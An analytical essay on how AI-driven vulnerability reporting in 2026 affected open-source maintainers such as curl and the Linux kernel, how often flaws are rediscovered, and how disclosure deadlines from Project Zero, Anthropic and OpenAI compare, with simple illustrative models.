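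curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Two weeks later there were fewer reports, but slop had already reached the new inbox, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*. On 1 March the project went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

After that the reports improved. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that slop was no longer a problem and that 15–16% of reports described a confirmed vulnerability, slightly more than in 2024. Reports were also arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. By May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

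In mid-2025, curl received three or four reports a week. If one in 25 was real, the project learned of about one vulnerability every seven weeks. At one report a day, with 15% of them real, it learns of about one a week. The project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November.

Stenberg found that about 43% of all reports over most of 2026 described real bugs that had no effect on security. If the April rate for vulnerabilities held all year, roughly four reports in ten led to no fix. These would include duplicates and complaints about behaviour that curl's manual already explains.

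Better AI tools probably contributed more to the improvement than the end of curl's bounty did. An audience member at Stenberg's talk in February said that their project had never had a bounty and had still seen a 600% increase in such reports. Reports to the Linux kernel's security list also improved, which the end of curl's bounty can't explain. The list went from about ten reports a week, after an increase that was all slop, to five or ten a day that were mostly correct, according to wtarreau (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*.

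### The effect on curl's team

In May, Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on security reports. He had worked about 50 hours a week on curl before the flood and was now working more. For the first time, his wife had told him she was worried about his hours. He wrote that he could have ignored the reports, but that the team felt responsible for fixing security problems in curl.

The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Within days they felt relieved, according to Stenberg (2026), and they went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. Paying customers could still get help during the break, so companies that depended on curl had a reason to buy a support contract, but none did. Stenberg concludes that commercial users weren't worried. These users may also have expected the maintainers to deal with anything serious whether or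 not anyone paid.

The problem continued after the break. In late August the team had to stop assessing reports for a few days to get a release out, and then faced an "extensive queue", mostly from AISLE, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*.

### Other projects

When Stenberg asked on social media in April whether other projects had seen the same trend, people from at least 27 said yes, including Firefox, Python, Django and Wireshark. He calls the poll unscientific, and maintainers with a complaint were more likely to answer. But counts from individual projects show the same trend. Messages to OpenSSL's security team rose from about nine a month to about 70. Evans (2026) reports in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that researchers are using GitHub's private channel for vulnerability reports at record scale. Large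 companies have also had to change their rules. Google, for example, suspended its open-source bounty from 1 October 2026.

Slop still turns up in some places. Solar Designer moderates oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. In *AI slops from Eve*, Solar Designer (2026) says he reluctantly approved three messages in September from an "automated security researcher" called Eve. He calls them slop, but he couldn't rule out that they had some value.

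Volunteers also object to some reports that are correct. Volunteers do much of the work on FFmpeg, a library for processing video. In 2025 its developers quarrelled publicly with Google after the company's agent Big Sleep found a flaw in code for playing video from a 1990s computer game. They fixed the flaw but complained that one of the world's richest companies was giving volunteers work, with a deadline before the flaw was made public, when it could have sent a patch or money. Google's defenders replied that the flaw put users at risk regardless of who had found it. Both points are reasonable, since who should write or fund the fix is a separate question from whether users should know about the flaw.

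The best survey evidence concerns pull requests rather than vulnerability reports. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of the code changes their projects receive are low-quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers named burnout as their main worry. The respondents may be tired of reviewing, which could affect their estimates, and the category includes good code produced with AI tools. But the results suggest that having more contributors doesn't protect a project from overload.

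### A queue that never clears

Finding flaws has become much cheaper than checking them. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, an engineer would need 1,780 hours to check them, which Contrast Security priced at $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan, before any fixes. A company that scans its own code pays for both the scan and the checking, but a stranger can pay to scan an open source project and leave the checking to volunteers.

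Suppose a project gets 30 reports a month, each takes six hours, and its maintainers have 80 hours a month between them. Handling them all would take 180 hours. In 80 hours the maintainers can finish about 13 reports, so about 17 more go unread each month.

After a year, 200 reports are waiting. If the maintainers take them in order, a new report will wait 15 months before anyone opens it. If 15% of all reports describe vulnerabilities, the backlog includes about 30 vulnerabilities that somebody outside the project has already found.

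The backlog grows as long as new reports take more time than the maintainers have. With 80 hours a month for 30 reports, they can keep up only if the average report takes no more than 2 hours and 40 minutes. If the average rises from two and a half hours to three, they go from having five hours to spare each month to falling behind by about three reports a month.

### Why a correct report can take longer than slop

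If a report describes a bug in a function that doesn't exist, an experienced maintainer can search the code for the name and close the report within minutes. If all 30 reports in the example were slop and took an hour each, the maintainers would need only 30 of their 80 hours to handle them.

A report that might be true takes more work. When a vulnerability is real, curl's team has to check it, patch it, work out which version introduced the mistake and write an advisory, while corresponding with the reporter. Stenberg says assessing each issue takes hours to days, but the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw.

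The hardest part is often deciding whether a real bug is also a vulnerability. AI models try strange combinations of curl's options, including ones no real program would use, until something unexpected happens. Stenberg says AI tools are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, but that people are too. Reports also take a long time to read, because they now run to hundreds of lines and often explain the same thing several times.

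Maintainers can't simply dismiss small flaws. The curl project assigns CVE numbers to its own vulnerabilities, but if it refuses one for a real flaw, the reporter can appeal and someone else may issue it. Every published fix also creates more work, because other people give it to their AI tools to search for similar mistakes.

### What helps

Remedies can reduce the number of reports, make each one quicker to handle, or bring in more people to handle them. Stenberg's guide for reporters mostly aims to make reports quicker to handle. He asks for a short opening paragraph written by a person, arguing that someone who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences doesn't understand it well enough to report it.

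He also asks for a proof of concept, a program that triggers the flaw. If it runs and does what the reporter claims, the maintainers know that something is wrong and can turn the program into a test for the fix. A proof of concept used to show that the reporter had put in some effort, but an AI tool can now write one after a prompt or two. The maintainers still have to run it, because some slop reports included code that had nothing to do with curl. Even if it works, they have to judge whether the behaviour matters to security.

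Stenberg thinks a patch that is 80% right still saves time. In the example, if a proof of concept and a patch together cut the work from six hours to two and a half, the backlog would stop growing. But a wrong patch can add work, because the maintainer has to understand the flaw well enough to see why the patch is wrong.

Some finders agree with a project on how quickly to send their reports. This protects the maintainers but doesn't fix the flaws. If a finder with 30 reports a month sends only 13, the other 17 wait with the finder instead of the project. That is still an improvement if the finder uses the time to remove duplicates and sends the worst flaws first. Such an agreement doesn't help much when the reports come from 30 people who don't know about each other.

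Limits based on reputation would restrict everyone without a good record. Most of curl's reports come from people who have never contacted the project before, many of them under pseudonyms, so a strict limit would shut out most of its reporters. One reader of Brockmeier's article suggested instead that each reporter pay a $10 deposit and get $20 back if the project accepted the bug as real. If only vulnerabilities counted, a reporter with a 15% chance of success would lose $7 per report on average. If ordinary bugs counted too, the chance would be about 58% and the reporter would gain $1.60 on average. Either way, $10 would pay for very little of a maintainer's six hours.

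AI can do some of the checking. In the Linux Foundation survey, three in four maintainers said they use AI tools to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for mistakes in its logic. For vulnerability reports, a tool could run the proof of concept and look for duplicates. Such a tool is less suited to judging severity, where AI-written reports already go wrong, so a person would still have to spend time on the final decision.

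curl has also tried to bring in more people. Since 26 October 2026 it has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public, where anybody can comment on a report or propose a fix. More than 90% of recent reports fell below high severity, so the change affects most of the work. Stenberg admits that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers get slightly more time to use these flaws. He hopes that strangers will take on some of the work.

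### The GitHub–Microsoft pilot

In a pilot called Codename MDASH, GitHub and its owner Microsoft checked AI findings before contacting maintainers. They reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

A Taiwanese news article, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes a Microsoft and GitHub trial on six open-source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. A Microsoft AI model scanned the code, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out how to fix it. By 15 November, the projects' maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes had reached users in a release.

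That is a fix rate of 56%, compared with 12% for the flaws Anthropic has reported. The careful checking probably helped. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a report used to take between half an hour and an hour, and that the pilot's reports were much quicker to work with. But all six projects also receive money from a GitHub security fund, so they may have had more time for fixes than the 680 projects Anthropic wrote to. The pilot had no comparison group that received unchecked findings, and Microsoft announced a new security model along with the results, so it had a reason to present them favorably.

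The researchers spent an average of about two days per project on manual checks. At that rate, checking 680 projects would take one person about six years if the average means two days of one person's time, or more than 40 years if it means two days for all seven researchers. A large AI company could afford either. But in the pilot, maintainers still had to accept and release the fixes. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depends on how much time maintainers have.

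### Honest newcomers and skilled researchers

Every way of limiting reports makes honest ones harder to submit, as Stenberg told the audience member whose project had no bounty to close. A student who has found her first real flaw has no reputation and may write with AI help because English isn't her first language, so she looks much like someone sending slop. A project that ignores unknown reporters will miss the flaw she found.

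AI also helps people like her start contributing. Most maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to take part. But more of them said that new contributors need extra mentoring than said they need less, and the people who mentor them are already behind with their reviews.

Skilled researchers used to stand out because few people could write a convincing report, and now anyone can produce one. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) suggests that some experienced researchers may retreat to private work and invitation-only bounties. Companies that run such bounties would then get these researchers' best findings, while open-source projects would rely more on people who report without pay. Any researcher who counted on payments from curl has already lost that income.

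### Does a correct report empower the maintainer?

A single correct report helps a maintainer by letting her remove a flaw she didn't know about. It helps less if someone else was about to report the same flaw. Stenberg thinks someone else would probably soon have reported the 45 findings curl received from Anthropic's scanner.

A steady flow of reports, even correct ones, can leave a maintainer less able to do the work she wants to do. She could ignore them, as curl did in July, but her conscience, her customers and her project's reputation make that hard. Within days of starting the July break, curl's maintainers were again working on parts of the code they had neglected while handling reports.

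In the queue example, the maintainers can fix only 13 flaws a month whether they receive 13 correct reports or 30. The extra 17 reports would help if the maintainers could pick out the most serious flaws and leave the rest. But they can't rely on the reporters' severity ratings, and checking those ratings takes much of the six hours. A finder who sends 13 well-checked reports therefore helps them more than one who sends 30 unchecked ones, even if all 30 are correct.

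curl's users may gain even when its maintainers don't, because each fix improves the software they run.

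## If many agents search the same code, does a finding stay secret?

How much a disclosure helps an attacker depends on how likely he was to find the flaw anyway. If he had a 30% chance of finding it before users installed a patch, reading the details adds 70 percentage points to his chance of knowing about it. If he had a 90% chance, it adds only 10. To estimate this, an assessor needs to know how often someone else independently finds the same flaw, which is called rediscovery.

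Rediscovery also limits what defenders gain from an embargo, in which the people who know of a flaw agree to keep it secret while somebody prepares a fix. An embargo does not stop an attacker who has found the flaw independently. Some maintainers now assume that if an AI model finds a flaw for one person, it will soon find it for others, and they have stopped keeping such flaws secret.

### Estimates from 2017

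Much of the early interest in rediscovery concerned spying. US intelligence agencies keep some vulnerabilities secret so they can break into other people's computers. If foreign spies and criminals rarely find the same flaws, this secrecy does the public little harm.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a report by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND, examined 207 exploits that a private group had developed between 2002 and 2016, and how many of the underlying flaws later became public. According to Clary's summary of the results in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (2017), the chance that somebody else would discover a given flaw was under 1% in the first 90 days and 5.7% in the first year. Over the whole period, 40% of the flaws became public, and the exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years.

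An employee of Exodus, a company that sells exploits, disputed these numbers and put the average life of an exploit closer to one year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that RAND counted only discoveries that became public, while critics of government secrecy worry about spies and criminals who find a flaw and tell nobody, according to The Intercept (2017). That could make RAND's estimate of shared discoveries too low, but Clary points out that it could also be too high, because rival intelligence agencies may search quite different software.

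Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a higher rate in *Taking Stock*. They collected 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in four products and counted how many flaws at least two separate parties had reported. The rate was 12.7% overall, with 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Their first version, published three months earlier, had given 15–20%, according to Naked Security. They lowered the estimate after learning that some of Chrome's duplicates came from Google's own testing system or from one person reporting twice.

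In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a second report within a month, while RAND's rate was below 1% after three months, so the length of time each study covered can't fully explain the difference. A likely reason is that people who report flaws for rewards and credit tend to search the same popular programs, while RAND's group was developing exploits to use or sell. Herr and colleagues think their figures are too low, since hardly anyone reports a flaw once a patch is out.

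### Duplicates in 2026

Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said that the kernel's security list was receiving duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before (quoted in Willison, 2026). In early May, in a discussion of the kernel's reporting rules, he put the number at about one a day over the previous week (Tarreau, 2026). By his earlier count, the list was getting 5–10 reports a day, so perhaps 10–20% were duplicates.

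Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that month of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". In his note, reproduced in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026), he says people on the security list spend all their time forwarding reports or replying that a bug was fixed weeks ago.

Other projects have noticed the same thing. On 28 April Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, started a debate on the oss-security mailing list that lasted for most of May. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) said he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a large language model (LLM) as trivial for others to find. Lang (2026), of Red Hat, replied that his team was getting reports of the same flaw from several independent groups while it was still under embargo. Greg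 KH (2026), a kernel maintainer, said the kernel got duplicate reports within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

The closest that debate comes to a measured rate is an estimate from a developer of Samba, a program for sharing files between computers. Bagnall (2026) says "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs had more than one report.

The OpenSSL advisory of June 2026 gives a similar figure, crediting more than one independent reporter for six of its eighteen flaws. Herr and colleagues found such credits for only two of the 57 flaws they sampled from OpenSSL's records for 2014–2016. The rise from 3.5% to 33% probably overstates the change, because the earlier sample left out minor flaws and OpenSSL's records didn't always mention a second finder. They name only one finder for Heartbleed, a famous flaw that two teams found within days of each other in 2014. It is also unclear how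 many of the people credited in 2026 used AI.

Flaws that somebody fixes before the finder reports them are another sign of rediscovery. Garrity notes that AISLE, which reported the OpenSSL flaw before Anthropic did, had also supplied a fix for it. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before they received a report, and somebody may have found each of those independently too. But a maintainer can remove a flaw by accident while rewriting old code, and an agent can report a flaw it found in an outdated copy of a program. The kernel's developers say that many of the reports they get are about bugs they have already fixed.

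A participant in the oss-security debate who signed as ROI AI doubted that duplicates are common. ROI AI had reported about a dozen flaws to one large project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer (2026) answered that many maintainers no longer reply to AI-generated reports they reject, so their silence is little evidence that the flaws were new.

### The chance that somebody else finds a flaw

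Suppose that k other people search the same code, and that each has a probability p of finding a particular flaw before the fix comes out. Each of them misses it with probability 1 − p. If their searches are independent, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 20 other agents search the same code and each has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With five other agents it is 23%, and with 100 it is over 99%. A project as popular as the Linux kernel can therefore get many duplicate findings even if each search is unreliable. In a small library that nobody else is searching, the flaw stays secret, however easy it would be to find.

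The 64% covers all 20 searchers, whether or not they are attackers. If only one of them is an attacker, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw is 5%, and if four are, it is about 19%. Duplicate findings may also rise only because there are more searchers, since P grows with k even when p stays the same.

### What changes when everyone uses the same model

The formula assumes that one person's success is independent of everyone else's. That is unrealistic if they all use the same AI model with similar prompts, because they will tend to find and miss the same flaws.

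Suppose that 10% of the flaws in a program are easy for a popular model, so that each person who uses it has a 41% chance of finding any one of them. The other 90% are hard, and each person has a 1% chance of finding any one of those. The average chance is still 5% (0.1 × 41% + 0.9 × 1%), but the chance that at least one of 20 people finds a randomly chosen flaw falls from 64% to 26%. The 20 people almost always find the easy flaws, often several times over, and usually miss the hard ones.

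A flaw that someone has already found is much more likely to be found by others. Out of 100 flaws, a single searcher finds on average 4.1 of the ten easy ones and 0.9 of the 90 hard ones, so 82% of the flaws she finds are easy. The chance that at least one of 20 other people finds the same flaw is therefore about 85%. Using the average of 5% for each searcher would give 64%, which is too low because it ignores that a flaw she found is probably an easy one.

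These numbers are invented, but older data also suggest that some kinds of flaw are rediscovered more often than others. Herr and colleagues cite figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, in which 28.1% of flaws in the second-highest severity category were rediscovered, compared with 16.9% in the highest. We would expect this pattern if less severe flaws are easier to find.

So the maintainers have a point. If one person uses a popular model to find a flaw, that is good evidence that others who search the same code with the same model will find it too. The evidence is weaker when the searchers' tools and methods differ more.

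### What the Linux kernel and HAProxy do now

In May Torvalds proposed that the Linux kernel's developers treat any security bug found by AI as public. Tarreau agreed but wanted to add an exception, which he didn't know how to word. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now says that anyone who used AI to find a bug "must treat it as public". The developers' reason is that several researchers tend to report such bugs at about the same time, often on the same day.

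Under the rule, reporters may describe the bug on a public list, but they still shouldn't post a reproducer, which is code or steps that trigger it. They should only mention that they have one, so that maintainers can ask for it privately. Tarreau thinks this will slow down amateurs who attack for fun and can't write an exploit themselves. He suspects that professional criminals already have many of these bugs, but he gives no evidence.

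At HAProxy, too, Tarreau has been moving away from embargoes. Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, quotes him as calling them pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find, because someone else could publish the same flaw the next day. In the oss-security debate, Tarreau (2026) said that he instead removes unnecessary details from the note that accompanies a fix, adds the fix to the public code and releases a new version.

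Publishing a fix without the details gets it to users quickly but makes it harder to recognise as a security fix. Perez (2026), a Debian developer, objected that this also hides security fixes from people like him, who have to decide which changes to pass on to their own users. An attacker with an AI model may be better at spotting them. Bagnall argues that having everyone install a fix at the same time matters more now that LLMs make it easier to turn a patch into an exploit, and that this takes some coordination in advance.

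Some arguments for working in public don't depend on rediscovery. In a later message, Stanley (2026) said that his projects were handling so many private reports that they were breaking embargoes by accident, and that a public report lets the wider community help with the fix. An overworked project might therefore be right to drop embargoes even if most of its flaws would have stayed secret.

### Is a flaw public once a model has found it?

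Bachmeyer (2026) argues for treating these flaws as public. An honest researcher who repeats the search will send the maintainer a duplicate report, but an attacker who repeats it can start using the flaw while the maintainer is still keeping it secret. The maintainer can't know who else has run the same tool, so Bachmeyer thinks the maintainer should refuse an embargo if it slows down the fix.

But even if one attacker knows about a flaw, most others may not. Suppose ten attackers could use one of the easy flaws in the example, and each has a 41% chance of finding it before the fix. At least one of them almost certainly will, but on average about six won't, and those six could learn of it from a public report. For one of the hard flaws, nearly all ten could. Joshua Peisach made a similar objection to the kernel's rule, saying that it draws a wide audience's attention to bugs that few people,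 if any, knew about. How much this matters depends on the damage one attacker can do alone. Nine more attackers would add little if a single criminal could break into every vulnerable server within a day, but they would add a lot if each attacks only a few companies a week.

Whether an attacker finds a flaw also depends on how much time and money a search takes. Stanley relayed a colleague's objection that public models are slow and expensive to use, so saying that anyone could repeat a finding amounts to saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw. Attackers also have to check what their tools report. An attacker who had time to check a random 100 of the 3,560 findings in Contrast Security's example would have less than a 3% chance of checking any particular one. He would do better if he could tell which findings were promising, and unlike a maintainer, he can stop as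 soon as he finds one that works.

Tarreau thinks an attacker's determination matters more than the strength of his model, since someone patient can run a small model many times. He tested this by asking a model on his own computer to look for a certain class of bug across the kernel's networking code. Without any further hint, it found one that had recently become public. So a determined person doesn't always need the strongest model. But this was only one bug, and Tarreau knew which class to ask for, which a less experienced attacker might not.

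The kernel's rule applies to all AI assistance, whether or not the public can use the model. The case for an embargo is stronger if Anthropic's partners used the restricted Claude Mythos Preview to find a flaw that no public model could find, because far fewer people could have repeated the search. The case weakens once public models can find the flaw too.

Findings could also leak through the AI companies. Greg KH claims that these companies train later versions of modern LLMs on what earlier versions produce, which would make any finding public. Stanley's colleagues replied that some business contracts forbid this, and that new data takes about six months to reach a public model. If they are right about the delay, retraining can't explain duplicates that arrive within days. The duplicates are much more likely to come from people running similar searches at about the same time.

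### Honest duplicates and silent attackers

All the 2026 figures on duplicates come from reported findings. Healey's objection to RAND's study applies to these figures too, because an attacker who finds a flaw doesn't report it to the maintainer. If a third of Samba's valid bugs have a second reporter, attackers could know about more or fewer than a third of them.

Attackers may rediscover a flaw less often than honest researchers do, because many honest researchers search famous projects for credit, while a criminal may prefer a neglected program that his victims use. They may also rediscover it more often, because they can keep searching old versions after honest researchers have moved on, and because a flaw that several honest people have found is probably easy for attackers to find too. Bachmeyer suggests that maintainers treat a duplicate report as a sign that a flaw is easy to find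 and fix it sooner. That seems sensible, since a second report is evidence about that particular flaw, while a project's overall duplicate rate is only an average.

Direct evidence about what attackers know is rare. Herr and colleagues mention one case, in which a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked tools from the US National Security Agency. The leak included five serious vulnerabilities, one of which had already been found in use elsewhere and then patched. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20%, but they warn against relying on it because nobody outside the agency knows how many other vulnerabilities the agency held. Still, a similar leak from attackers who use AI agents would be better evidence of what those attackers find than any count of duplicate reports.

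## How long should a finding stay secret, and who gains from the delay?

While a maintainer works on a fix in secret, most attackers don't know about the flaw, but users can't defend themselves against an attacker who does. Finders have commonly given maintainers 90 days before publishing. In November 2026, Anthropic and Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, announced that they would cut this to 30 days, though Anthropic's change applies only to serious flaws. OpenAI sets no deadline.

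### Who knows about the flaw at each stage

At first, only the finder and anyone who has independently found the same flaw know about it. The finder can report it, sell it, use it in an attack or protect her own computers against it. Once she tells the maintainer, he can write a patch, but his users are no safer until he releases it. If either of them also tells selected partners, those partners can prepare updates, switch off the affected feature or watch their networks for attacks. After publication, anyone with the skill can take the same precautions, and skilled attackers can write an exploit.

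An extra day of secrecy helps users if the maintainer needs that day to finish the patch. If he isn't working on one, the delay only postpones when other attackers learn of the flaw and when users can look for another way to protect themselves.

A finder can announce that a vulnerability exists before publishing its details. In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within a week of reporting a vulnerability, which product it affected and when the disclosure deadline would expire. Schneier (2025) describes this change in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* and says he has mixed feelings about it. Customers who see such a notice can press the supplier for a fix, but attackers with AI agents also learn which product is worth searching.

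### The deadlines compared

Under Project Zero's old rule, called 90+30, a company had 90 days to release a patch. If it did, the team published the details 30 days after the patch came out, so that users had time to install it. In the example in Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a company releases a patch on day 47 and the details come out on day 77. If the company missed the deadline, Project Zero published on day 90, though it could allow 14 more days for a patch that was nearly ready.

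On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that, under a new rule, Project Zero would publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not they had been fixed. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero will publish earlier if the product's maker asks, and may do so if somebody else has already made the details public. A separate Google policy covers flaws that attackers are already using. Hardware makers may occasionally get longer, as they did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

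Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set a deadline of 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for all others. These deadlines apply to reports Anthropic sends from 1 January 2027. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, according to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days and can be extended by another seven. After a patch comes out, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45.

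OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) doesn't commit to a strict timeline. OpenAI usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent but reserves the right to publish without it, for example if attackers are using the flaw or the maintainer isn't addressing the problem diligently. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix. Anthropic now cites progress in AI as a reason for the opposite policy.

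The table shows how many days after the report full details would come out in three cases, ignoring extensions.

| Policy | Patch on day 20 | Patch on day 47 | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 90 + 30 | 50 | 77 | 90 |
| Project Zero from 13 November 2026 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Project Zero from 2 February 2027 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Project Zero from 3 January 2028 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Anthropic from 2027, high or critical | 50 | 30 | 30 |
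| Anthropic from 2027, other flaws | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| OpenAI | No set day | No set day | No set day |

For now, Project Zero's new rule keeps the details of quickly patched flaws secret longer than the old one did. It changes little for companies that miss the deadline, since Project Zero already published unfixed flaws on day 90. The cuts to 60 and 30 days will bring the large change.

Anthropic's rule can keep details secret longer when there is a patch than when there isn't, to give users time to install it. The wording is confusing, though. VulnCheck complained that in the previous version Anthropic promised in one sentence to publish details after the deadline or a patch, whichever came first, and in another to wait after the patch. The new version keeps both sentences. They are compatible if Anthropic publishes an outline first and the full details later, which is the reading used in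 the table.

Anthropic's new deadlines also exclude AI findings that no human has reviewed. Outside firms had reviewed only about a third of its reports by November, so the deadlines may not cover most of what it sends.

### Why the finders want shorter deadlines

Project Zero and Anthropic both argue that a flaw is now less likely to stay secret for 90 days, because other people's AI models find the same flaws. Anthropic says it is seeing this happen more often but gives no rate. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate reports to its bug bounty as in 2023, though this may partly reflect a larger number of reports overall. The security researcher Himanshu Anand declared in May that the 90-day policy was dead, according to The Hacker News (2026).

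Suppose attackers have a 50% chance of finding a flaw within 90 days, and the risk is the same every day. Their chance of finding it within 30 days is then about 21%. A maintainer who releases a patch on day 30 instead of day 90 more than halves the chance that attackers find the flaw first. But if the patch still takes 90 days and the finder publishes on day 30, attackers can read about an unfixed flaw for 60 days. Whether a shorter deadline protects users depends mostly on whether it makes the patch arrive sooner.

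Silvanovich also argues that waiting to publish the details of a flaw after it is patched has become pointless, since attackers with AI models can work out the flaw from the patch almost at once. She thinks the wait gives users a false sense of secrecy. Google's own bounty team still waits at least 30 days after a fix before it automatically publishes a report, and Anthropic also kept a 30-day wait. Attackers can see the patch during either wait, but the delay may slow down those who can't analyse it themselves.

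The last reason to use a set date is that software can then handle the schedule. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it often had to write to a company several times before they agreed on whether a flaw was fixed.

### What the best deadline depends on

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long a vulnerability should stay secret. A planner acting for the public sets the disclosure deadline, and a software company then decides when to release its patch. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best deadline as one long enough for the company to write a patch but short enough to make it hurry.

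A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows why. If the company releases its patch by the deadline, the total cost to society is:

Total cost = K/t + s × t

Here t is the day of the patch, K/t is the cost of producing it by then, and s is the daily harm from attackers who find the flaw while it is secret. A faster patch costs more because the company has to take people off other work. Let K be 3.6 million, so a patch on day 60 costs $60,000.

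| Patch released | Cost of the patch | Total if secret harm is $1,000 a day | Total if secret harm is $4,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | $120,000 | $150,000 | $240,000 |
| Day 60 | $60,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 |
| Day 120 | $30,000 | $150,000 | $510,000 |

With secret harm of $1,000 a day, day 60 is best for society. But suppose the company bears only a quarter of the harm, through lost customers, and its users bear the rest. Without a deadline, the company would wait until day 120, when its own costs are lowest.

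A 60-day deadline, after which the flaw is made public, gives the company a reason to release its patch on time. Suppose an unfixed flaw does $16,000 of harm a day once it is public, and the company bears $4,000 of that. Around day 60, each further day of delay would save the company only about $1,000 on the patch, which is less than the $4,000 it would lose, so it releases the patch by the deadline.

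A 15-day deadline would backfire. Meeting it would cost the company more than missing it, so the company would release the patch on day 30. For 15 days, attackers could read about an unpatched flaw, and the total cost would rise to $375,000.

If more attackers find the flaw independently and secret harm rises to $4,000 a day, the best deadline falls from 60 days to 30. It would also fall to 30 if AI agents made patches four times cheaper. But if a surge in reports overloads reviewers and makes each patch four times more expensive, the best deadline rises to 120 days. If secret harm and the cost of patches both quadruple, the best deadline stays at 60 days. Rediscovery alone therefore doesn't justify a shorter deadline, because AI can also slow maintainers down.

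The deadline also has to matter to whoever writes the patch. If the company bore only a sixteenth of the harm, it wouldn't release a patch before day 60, however early the finder published. A volunteer has no customers to lose, though he may care about his users and reputation.

There is some evidence that disclosure makes companies release patches faster. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) cites a 2010 study by Arora and colleagues that found this effect. According to Security Magazine, Project Zero reported at the start of 2020 that companies were fixing 97.7% of its findings within 90 days. Neither result shows how many companies could fix flaws within 30 days.

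### The objections and the replies

Software companies told Project Zero that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while the companies were still improving how they produce patches. Project Zero accepted this, so the 30-day deadline starts only in 2028. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys thinks the objection is fair, but told Infosecurity Magazine that "the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline". That is true of flaws attackers would have found anyway, but publishing the others gives attackers information they would not have had.

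The OpenSSL flaw in the first section shows that a 30-day deadline can be hard to meet. By OpenSSL's dates, the project took 43 days from the report to the fix, which would just meet Anthropic's new 45-day deadline for less severe flaws. If the flaw had counted as high severity, the deadline would have been 30 days, and OpenSSL would have needed the 14-day extension and finished with one day to spare.

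So far, Anthropic has applied its publication deadlines less strictly than they are written. It allows more time for some fixes, such as those in critical infrastructure or those that require a change to an internet standard. It is also giving maintainers another 30 days before it publishes serious reports that are already past the old 90-day deadline.

Companies also warned that they would fix whatever had a deadline first, even if another finder had reported something worse. Project Zero answers that a gradual schedule should lead companies to improve until they can fix every reported flaw quickly. That may work for a large company that can hire, but a team that can fix only 13 flaws a month still has to choose which of 30 to fix. If every finder adopted the same deadline, the team would tend to fix flaws in the order they arrived.

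Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws partly addresses this problem. The harm from delay depends on how likely attackers are to find a flaw and how much damage they can do with it. Silvanovich rejects setting deadlines by severity because severity doesn't change that likelihood, but it does change the damage. In the model, quadrupling the harm a flaw does, both before and after publication, shortens the best deadline from 60 days to 30.

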